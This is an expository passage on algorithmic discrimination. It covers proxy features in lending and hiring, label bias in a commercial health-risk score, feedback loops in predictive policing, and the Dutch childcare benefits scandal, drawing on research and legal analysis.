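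These estimates tend to make strong proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. If 95% of the people who share some feature belong to the group, the estimated share is only (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 86%. An auditor looking for features that reach 95% would miss this one, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to allow for the error in the estimates. Lowering the threshold doesn't work if the auditor is testing postcodes, because the estimates of race came partly from the postcodes.

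### What counts as a proxy

On the broadest definition, any feature correlated with a protected characteristic is a proxy for it. Tschantz, who compares the definitions in use, objects that this covers almost everything. Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on which population is considered, since a feature could be uncorrelated with race across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta. And some correlated features seem innocent. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is correlated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

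*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter definition, in which the feature and the characteristic must each predict the other. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the changing room a person uses is a proxy for their sex. Their locker number is not a proxy under this definition, even though their sex can be inferred perfectly from it, because sex does not determine which of a hundred lockers a person uses. Someone could still use locker numbers to discriminate by sex. In correspondence with Tschantz, Datta and colleagues replied that a proxy arises once someone uses the locker number to compute the changing room.

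Prince and Schwarcz (2020) look instead at why the feature is useful. For them, proxy discrimination occurs when a feature helps to predict the target because of its link with the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Women on average drive more safely than men, so an insurer barred from using sex may find that part-time work predicts fewer claims. It does so because more women than men work part-time, not because working part-time makes anyone a better driver.

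The lender's model fits this definition exactly. Within group one, the approval rate was 60% in both areas, and within group two it was 30% in both, so area has no predictive value once the group is known. An auditor can check for this by fitting the model with and without the protected characteristic and comparing the weights. Here, the weight on area falls from 18 percentage points to zero when group is included.

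The check is less reliable when features overlap heavily. If two features predict the target equally well, some fitting methods split the weight evenly between them and others may put all of it on either one, so the result can depend on the software. Sharma objects to a similar definition from the Federal Reserve, under which a feature counts as a proxy only if its predictive value comes entirely through the group. A feature that reveals race almost perfectly would not count if it also had a slight connection of its own with the target.

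Under causal definitions, whether a feature is a proxy depends on how it came to be linked to the characteristic. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if the characteristic influences it, as sex influences whether someone attends a women's college. Tschantz's counterexample is an employer that wants to avoid people with high healthcare costs and so prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Being willing to gather carts doesn't cause low healthcare costs, or the reverse, but the employer could still use one to select for the other because good health causes both.

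Under EU law, using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can amount to direct discrimination, which generally can't be justified. Weerts and colleagues cite a British case about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 62 therefore had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. Although the rule didn't mention sex, it was direct discrimination because only men could be disadvantaged by it. British courts require an exact match between the criterion and the characteristic, while the EU's Court of Justice has been a little more flexible. Under either approach, living in an area where 80% of residents belong to one group would almost certainly not be linked closely enough to that group, so a lender using it would face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could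 try to justify.

A feature that reveals a protected characteristic does no harm until it affects a decision. Tschantz calls the ability to reveal the characteristic "capacity" and distinguishes it from "use". A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a program that handles photographs need not treat people differently because of it. In a points score, anyone can see from the weights how a feature is used. With a more complicated model, an auditor can change one feature and see whether the output changes, though this can miss indirect effects. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that ignores an applicant's degree subject but gives heavy weight to years of programming. Changing the subject on the form would not change the score, but people who choose computer science start programming earlier, so their choice of subject still affects it.

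### Measuring how much a feature reveals

Most measures of how well a feature predicts a protected characteristic are averages over everyone in the data, so they can hide a feature that identifies part of a group. Weerts and colleagues tested a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. On their scale, 0 means no connection and 1 means that each fact determines the other. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 as a guide to sex, although virtually everyone recorded as "husband" was male and virtually everyone recorded as "wife" was female. Other categories, such as "unmarried", were less informative about sex and lowered the average.

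In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure how well features in combination reveal a protected characteristic by training a second model to predict it from all the other features. They score this model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In the lender's case, the AUC is 0.80 using area alone and 0.90 using area and school together.

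They then used this measure in an experiment on seven datasets, five of tabular personal records and two of medical images. They damaged the training data by removing members of the disadvantaged group, changing some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and strengthening or weakening the proxies, but left the test data unchanged. Removing people did less harm than the research literature had led them to expect, while biased outcomes combined with proxies could do far more harm than removing people.

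The lender's model can reproduce the old bias only because the lender approved the two groups at different rates and area is correlated with group. If the lender had approved both groups at 45%, area would not have predicted approval, and the model would have treated the two areas alike. If it had approved them at 60% and 30%, but each area had been half group one and half group two, the model would have had no way to treat the groups differently.

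### A lender's test for proxies

Sharma's paper offers a test that looks for a feature's most revealing value instead of an average. For each value of the feature, or each band of values if it is a number, the auditor calculates what share of the people there belong to the group. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it. Sharma fixes B and lets T vary, because a fixed T would give small minorities almost no protection. If T were always 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group for a group that makes up half the data, but about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3%.

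Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 invented records, with 20% of people in the group and B set at 19, which puts the threshold at 82.6%. One feature revealed group membership only in a narrow band of middle values. At the strongest setting, the test put the group's share in that band at 91%, while the ordinary correlation between feature and group was almost zero (0.02). The test was less reliable near the threshold. When Sharma built this feature to sit exactly on the threshold, the measured share averaged 78%, so the test would tend to miss the feature.

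On the 1994 census data, again with B at 19, the test picked out "husband" and "wife", work in private households (94% of those workers were women) and various countries of birth. Mutual information performed poorly here. It ranked birth in the United States above birth in the Philippines as an indicator of being Asian, although only 1% of the US-born people in the data were Asian, against 95% of those born in the Philippines. A US birthplace is evidence that a person is not Asian, but mutual information doesn't distinguish evidence for a characteristic from evidence against it.

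For a second dataset, a 2018 survey of Californians, Sharma lowered B to 3. Education then counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race", whose members were 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. The threshold was 28%, so this was a narrow result, and with B at 19 education would have passed easily. (Sharma also proposes adjusting such features instead of deleting them. One kind of adjustment kept 51% to 89% of what education added to the model's accuracy, depending on its strength.)

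The result therefore depends heavily on B, which Sharma lets the lender choose. In the invented example, area has a Bayes factor of 4, and area and school together have one of 16. With B set to 19, the test would pass both features, although together they cut the impact ratio to 0.06. Sharma acknowledges that the test checks only single features and that several can each pass and still reveal the group together, so the paper recommends that lenders also check for disparate impact. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. These ties are no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but lenders have an interest in a high B, and nobody outside them has set one.

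### When a proxy is also relevant

Ana's 12-mile commute is harder to judge than the lender's areas, because distance can predict turnover but can also stand in for race. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, reports that Evolv, which made software for predicting staff turnover, stopped using distance for that reason. Other companies kept it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) concludes that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with race to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to make up for that correlation.

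They describe models with this problem as "too good". People can challenge a model as inaccurate if it copies the decisions of biased selectors or rests on poor data. But a model that uses commuting distance may accurately predict who will leave a job, which makes it easier to defend in a disparate-impact case.

Part of the weight on distance may reflect race rather than commuting. The call centre's formula deducted 0.5 months for each mile. Suppose the company fitted it again with race included, and the deduction fell to 0.3 months. That 0.3 would reflect the commute itself, as far as these records can show, and the other 0.2 would come from distance standing in for race. Of the six months Ana lost for her 12 miles, 2.4 would be a penalty for living where people of a certain race tend to live.

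People who object to using such a feature tend to start from the law's purpose. Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination can produce the very outcomes a ban was meant to prevent. For instance, the EU's Court of Justice has forbidden insurers to set premiums by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims. An insurer that instead based premiums on whether customers work part-time would bring back much of the difference the court had ruled out. Tschantz also cites Westreich and Grimmelmann, who would require employers to show that a model is not merely using its features as a proxy for race, and would treat employers who can't as if they had used race itself.

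The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole are more hesitant. As Tschantz reports their view, the law bans even statistically rational discrimination because the ban helps catch irrational discrimination and because openly sorting people by race reinforces contempt for them. A proxy that nobody has noticed is often rational and too well hidden to reinforce contempt. Alexander and Cole expect that somebody will eventually notice it, but leave open whether using it would be wrong even then. Tschantz adds the practical worry that a strict ban on proxies would rule out almost all classification, since nearly every useful feature is correlated with some protected characteristic.

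The case against proxies is strongest for the 0.2 months. A company that could not lawfully deduct them for race is no more justified in deducting them for distance, and Alexander and Cole's argument does little to defend a company that has run the comparison and knows what the deduction contains. The 0.3 months are more defensible, because long commutes may wear people out. But they still fall more heavily on whichever group lives further away, and if landlords or banks once kept that group out of nearer districts, the company is passing on the effects of that earlier discrimination.

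*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law review article, considers several ways a law could limit proxies, including banning them altogether, comparing the proxy power of competing algorithms, and capping proxy power at a level that lawmakers adjust as they learn more. Yang and Dobbie argue that banning features is unnecessary, because two simple statistical methods can remove race's direct and proxy effects even when every feature is correlated with race.

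### Using proxies on purpose

Proxies can also hide deliberate discrimination, a practice lawyers call masking. In a crude version, redlining, American companies refused services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a subtler version. Suppose a company finds that 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. It can turn these people away without recording anyone's skin colour, and none of the three features would look suspicious on a form.

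The resulting formula might be identical to one that a computer produced by accident, so no one could tell the intent from reading it. An outsider could still compare the groups' outcomes, but proving direct discrimination under American law would probably require emails, witnesses or some record of how the company chose its features.

Barocas and Selbst thought masking was the smaller danger. They told the EEOC that intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it in such a complicated and expensive way. The expense deters employers less now than it did in 2015, because software can search for such combinations cheaply. But it is still true, as they also argued, that an employer that fits a model to its old records can end up with the same combination without looking for it.

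## Predicting the wrong quantity: health costs in place of health needs

The proxies described so far are features. A system can also discriminate because of its target, the quantity it predicts.

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients, and picks them by predicting their medical costs for the next year. Each chronic illness adds $4,000 a year to the costs of patients in group one, but only $3,000 for patients in group two, who find it harder to get to a doctor. If the hospital helps anyone whose predicted costs are at least $12,000, patients in group one qualify with three illnesses and patients in group two need four, even if every prediction is exactly right.

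The formula can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. If it includes last year's spending, it will predict $9,000 for a patient who cost $9,000 last year, and it will be correct. Developers usually check such a formula by comparing its predictions with the actual bills, which would reveal no problem. Researchers call this problem label bias, because the recorded values of a target are also called labels.

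### A score for choosing patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The paper did not name the product, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, the business services arm of UnitedHealth Group.

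The score uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It leaves out race, unlike the kidney-function formulas of the time. The target is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctor, who saw some information from their records and considered whether they would benefit.

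Spending was the normal choice of target. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. The choice also seemed reasonable, since sicker patients cost more on average and the programmes are partly meant to save money.

### The same score, but sicker patients

Obermeyer and colleagues could study this commercial system more closely than outside researchers usually can, because they had the score's inputs, the scores and data on what later happened to the patients. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

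The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses can mislead, because someone who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. So the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality, going by earlier long-term studies. (Test results have a similar weakness, since a patient has to come in for the test. But if Black patients were tested and diagnosed less often, the true gap in health was probably larger than the recorded one.)

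The score looked fair as a prediction of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have concluded that the score treated both groups alike and, if anything, slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

### Why equal illness cost less

Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Part of this gap arose because some conditions cost more to treat than others, but it was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same illnesses.

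Black patients also received a different mix of care from White patients. They had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Their surgery and specialist care cost less, and their dialysis cost more. This is roughly what we would expect if they were getting treatment later.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps even insured patients from getting care, through distance, lack of transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and that these barriers affect Black patients more because they are poorer on average. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data can't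 show how much each cause contributes, but any cause that lowers spending without lowering illness also lowers a patient's predicted need.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The best-known result, from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy.

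The simulation never swapped in White patients from below the cut-off, although many of them were also sicker than some of the people above it. It also used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no formula would have in advance. So 46.5% measures how unequal the original ranking was, and a better formula would probably not produce it. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (2026), a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, instead presents the rise to 46.5% as the result of correcting the target. When Obermeyer and colleagues did change the target, the share of Black patients reached 26.7%.

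### Changing the target

For that experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers then took the 3% of patients each model scored highest and calculated their share of all patients' costs and illness.

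| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As expected, each model does best on its own target. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar, which slightly understates the differences. The group selected by predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost accounts for about a quarter less spending and about 40% more illness, and its share of Black patients is nearly double. A hospital would have a reason to keep the old target only if it wanted to find expensive patients rather than ill ones.

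The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

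This remedy differs from those proposed for proxies, which mostly involve removing or adjusting features. In a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and co-authors advise developers to worry about the target instead. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, quotes their argument that a system with the wrong target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include", but that if the target is right, we may even want race and postcode among the features because they can improve the prediction.

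### Optum's reply

Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company called their conclusions misleading, saying the model was only one of many pieces of information health systems were supposed to use, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

Nobody disputed the first point, and Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested the second. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors may not be entirely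 responsible, but their judgement did very little to correct the score.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after the press reported the study. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the letter objected to the use of "historic spending to triage and diagnose current patients". The complaint is closer to one of indirect discrimination than direct, because the score left out race and nobody has suggested that Optum meant to disadvantage Black patients.

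### Later tests of cost as a target

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports the same kind of bias in care-management models trained on data from a nationally representative American survey, so the problem was not limited to one company's customers.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for a way to detect a bad target before anyone builds the full system. They trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimated how many records it needed for each group. The two numbers should be close if the Black and White patients selected as high-risk under a target are alike. With only 1,024 patients, they found a clear difference for total cost but none distinguishable from zero for chronic conditions. However,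 a small difference shows that the selected patients are similar across groups, not that they need help most.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the commercial score using synthetic records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average the predictions were almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36. But they were too low by 0.78 for the sickest third, mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for everyone else.

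Part of the racial gap therefore arises because the score underestimates how ill very sick patients of both races are, and Black patients are more often very sick. The sickest third included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. The rest of the gap is between similarly sick patients. Within the same third, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A model trained on chronic conditions removed most of the overall gap but left 0.13 conditions.

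Modenesi and colleagues also compared women with men, and found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This would happen if women's care costs more for the same number of conditions. The commercial score showed a much smaller gap, 0.11. The same target can therefore put one group at a disadvantage and favour another, and someone who checks only race will miss the gap between women and men.

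### Use of care as a target

Some newer systems predict visits or admissions instead of spending, but people who struggle to get care also make fewer visits. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tests its fairness methods by predicting who will make ten or more medical visits in a year. That target is sensible for a clinic deciding how many staff to hire, but poor for deciding who needs care. Balancing the predictions between groups would not fix this, because the predictions are checked against visit records, which understate the needs of people who struggle to get care.

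*Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* (2026) tries to estimate how much care such records leave out. One model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits, almost exactly the 137,301 that people had made, but this accuracy did not show whether people had gone without care. A second model, trained on a different population to gauge the effect of barriers to care, predicted about 9% more visits and nearly 10% more hospital admissions. The two populations may differ in other ways, so this is at best a rough estimate of the missing care.

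Emergency visits are a partial exception, since people who can't see a doctor early may end up in an emergency room. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) examines a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays. The model's predictions matched actual hospital stays slightly better for African American and Hispanic patients than for white patients. This is reassuring about the predictions, but Optum's score passed the same sort of check on cost and still understated Black patients' health needs.

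Illness may not be the right target either. A care programme should presumably go to the people it will help most, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume these are the people with the greatest needs. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) compared choosing patients by predicted risk with choosing them by predicted benefit, among people on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Choosing by benefit led to meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits, and it favoured people with a new diagnosis, a new medication or a refused insurance claim. Choosing by risk favoured people with several long-standing illnesses, whom an extra nurse may not be able to help much. If this holds up elsewhere, a count of chronic conditions is a better target than cost but not a very good one.

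### When cost is the only record

Sometimes a hospital has no usable record of health and has to predict cost. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that leaving out information can then help. The usual advice is to include every feature available, because extra information rarely makes a prediction worse. They prove that this can fail when the target is not the thing one cares about. Take patients who are alike on the features already in the model. If a further feature goes up with cost among these patients, but goes down with need or has no connection with it, adding it improves the prediction of cost and worsens the prediction of need. (The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the added feature.)

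The invented hospital fits this rule. Suppose its two groups are the same size and equally ill, and the formula uses only the number of illnesses each patient has. It predicts the average cost for each number of illnesses, which is $10,500 for three and $14,000 for four. With the cut-off at $12,000, everyone with four illnesses gets help and nobody with three does, regardless of group. If the formula also uses last year's spending, it predicts every patient's cost exactly, but it discriminates again.

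Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in the synthetic data from the Obermeyer study. They trained one model to predict cost from all 150 features, and another from the 128 that remained after removing past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and also selected more Black patients. The *Playbook*'s warning is therefore a little too strong, because a bad target does more damage with some features than with others. Removing features is still unlikely to remove all of the bias, since in a real hospital the diagnoses also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

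### A test for any target

Anyone can examine a model's target without seeing its formula. They can compare what the organisation wants to predict with what it has recorded, and ask which groups the difference affects.

The call centre wanted good workers but recorded how many months people stayed. Length of stay is a poor measure for anyone who did the job well but left early, perhaps because of child care or a long bus journey. A hospice service may want to find people who need palliative care, but if its records show only who received it, they leave out most of the people in need. *The PALLI-AI Framework* points out that the old, the frail and people dying of something other than cancer are among the least likely to reach such services. Courts and police forces have a similar problem when they use arrests as a record of crime.

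The size of the gap can depend on the place. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania wanted to predict homelessness and had records of who used homelessness services. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges that these records miss people who sleep in cars, on friends' sofas or on the street. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, so the developers counted service use over a full year. In a warmer place, the same target would probably miss many more people.

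The question about groups is the hardest to answer because it usually requires a second source of information. As Modenesi and colleagues note, an audit that compares predictions with the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect it because the hospital kept blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. The call centre has only tenure records, so it would have to find out how well people did the job. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real outcome for a small sample when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. The call centre could start by having someone listen to a few hundred calls.

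## Records shaped by earlier suspicion: welfare fraud and policing

Police record an arrest only if an officer is there to make it, and a welfare office records a fraud only if somebody opened an investigation. Such records depend on both what people did and who was watching them. Researchers could check the hospital's bills against blood tests, but a fraud department has no similar check for people it has never investigated. When it uses a score to choose whom to investigate, the score also determines whose fraud can appear in its next records.

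### Only the people someone chose to investigate

Suppose a city pays benefits to men and women, and 20% of each group have broken the rules. The city picks 1,000 men at random and finds that 200 have broken them. It investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours and finds that 400 have broken them. In the city's files, women look twice as likely as men to cheat. A model fitted to these files will give women higher risk scores, and a more flexible model will do the same, because the files contain no evidence against the pattern.

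The city could expose the mistake by investigating a random sample of women, but it may be reluctant to, because random checks find half as many cheats as investigations based on tips.

The definition of an offence can determine who appears in the records. VICE describes a police pilot in the Dutch town of Roermond, in which cameras captured the number plate, make and year of passing cars and an algorithm flagged some of them to officers. The police were looking for "mobile banditry", a label for crimes such as theft, pickpocketing and drug trafficking. According to the Amnesty International report that VICE summarises, the term explicitly excludes Dutch nationals, so the same crimes committed by a Dutch person would not count as mobile banditry.

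### Two districts and one patrol

Suppose the police use their records to choose where to patrol. Two districts have equal crime, but the police have 60 recorded incidents for the first and 40 for the second, perhaps because they once had a station in the first. Each day their only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, sees one incident and records it. After 100 days the totals are 160 and 40.

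The first district's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%, although the districts are still identical. An analyst who checked the forecasts against the records would find the forecasts correct every day, because the patrol always found crime where the system sent it. Crime in the second district could double and nobody would record it. A small initial gap is enough to start the loop. If the records had begun at 51 and 49, they would have ended at 151 and 49.

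### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested a published algorithm for this effect. It came from PredPol, one of the largest sellers of software that tells police where to patrol. PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquakes, on the theory that one crime tends to set off others nearby. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in a place:

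rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the place's background rate. The sum adds a term for each earlier incident recorded there, where t is the time since that incident. θ sets how much extra crime each incident is supposed to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

To judge the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime in Oakland without using police data. They built an artificial population with the city's demographic make-up and gave it the rates of drug use found in a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

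Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. Police using it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, though estimated drug use was about equal. In a second simulation, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra incidents to its data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly shifted towards the places it had already flagged.

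The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how fast a real feedback loop would run. The survey is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers drug use while police records of drug crime also cover selling, and national rates may not fit Oakland. But these errors would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold gap.

PredPol told Mic that it does not predict drug crime, because drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The Markup (2021) also points out that Lum and Isaac's study used no actual PredPol predictions. The study therefore shows what the algorithm does with drug records, but not that any police force used it that way. In its reply, the company concedes Lum and Isaac's main point, that some police records are unfit for prediction.

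Burglary and car theft are safer choices, since victims usually report them whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum and Isaac warn that reporting also varies with how far residents trust the police. (Some critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports and the study used arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the wording.)

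According to The Markup, PredPol's founders found in their own Los Angeles study that people of colour were arrested at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either picked the right places, because analysts often work from the same records.

### A proof, and a correction

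Ensign and colleagues replaced the rule "go where the records are highest" with a lottery. They imagined an urn with a ball for each recorded incident, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they see a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The researchers assumed that officers see crime at each district's true rate, which is generous to the police. At first, they also assumed that all records come from patrols.

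If the districts have equal crime, this system does not send all patrols to one district, but it never corrects toward an even split either. Its long-run split is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, the first ends up with 60% of the patrols on average, and with between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, and the one that results depends on chance in the early records.

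Ensign and colleagues prove that if crime rates differ even slightly, the lottery eventually sends all the patrols to the district with more crime. Suppose a visit to one district has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, and a visit to the other has an 11% chance. The second district should get only 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets all of them. In this basic version, that could take an extremely long time. From an even start, the quieter district's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their original number before the other district had 90% of the total. Programs that discard old records, as PredPol does, can reach that point much sooner because the old records no longer dilute the new ones.

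The researchers also simulated the lottery with the Oakland data, making old records count for less over time. They compared the district that had the most recorded drug incidents to the one that had the second most, and then to a district picked at random.

| Busiest district compared with | Past records | Share of patrols it should get | Share it gets from patrol records alone | Share it gets if reports count for half |
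|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runner-up | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | 60% |
| A random district | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | 66% |

The last column follows from their formula for systems that also use residents' reports. We can check its first entry using the estimated number of drug incidents a day, which is 3.69 in the busiest district and 2.82 in the runner-up. Half of the weight goes to reports, which arrive regardless of patrols, and the other half depends on where the patrols go. If the busiest district gets 60% of patrols, its new records come to 3.69 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.95, and the runner-up's come to 2.82 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.97. The busiest district's share of new records is therefore also 60%, so its share of patrols doesn't change.

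Reports thus remove most of the error, as long as residents of both districts report crime equally readily, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some remains. A police force could probably accept 60% instead of 56.7%, but not 100%.

Their correction is to throw away some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to one district and 10% to another, the police should discard 90% of the incidents that patrols discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. If the districts have equal crime and each visit finds one incident, 100 days of patrols would produce 90 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Discarding would leave nine in each. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, this change replaced wild swings in the predictions with noisy movement around the right ratio.

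The correction works only if the police sometimes visit both districts. In the loop that ended at 160 and 40, the second district had no new records for the correction to keep. The correction also adjusts for how often officers visit, but not for what they do there. If they search more people per visit in one district, the records will remain skewed, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in that case.

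### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score parents' applications for help with childcare costs by the risk that they were incorrect. One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so the model used nationality directly rather than through a proxy. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores.

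Amnesty called this racial profiling in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), its report on the model. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it imposed a €2.75 million fine. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the data protection authority and the Dutch press also criticised the use of income.

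The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Evictions, broken homes and financial ruin followed, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), and the government resigned in January 2021. The state also took some of the victims' children into care. A government letter published as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful demands for repayment.

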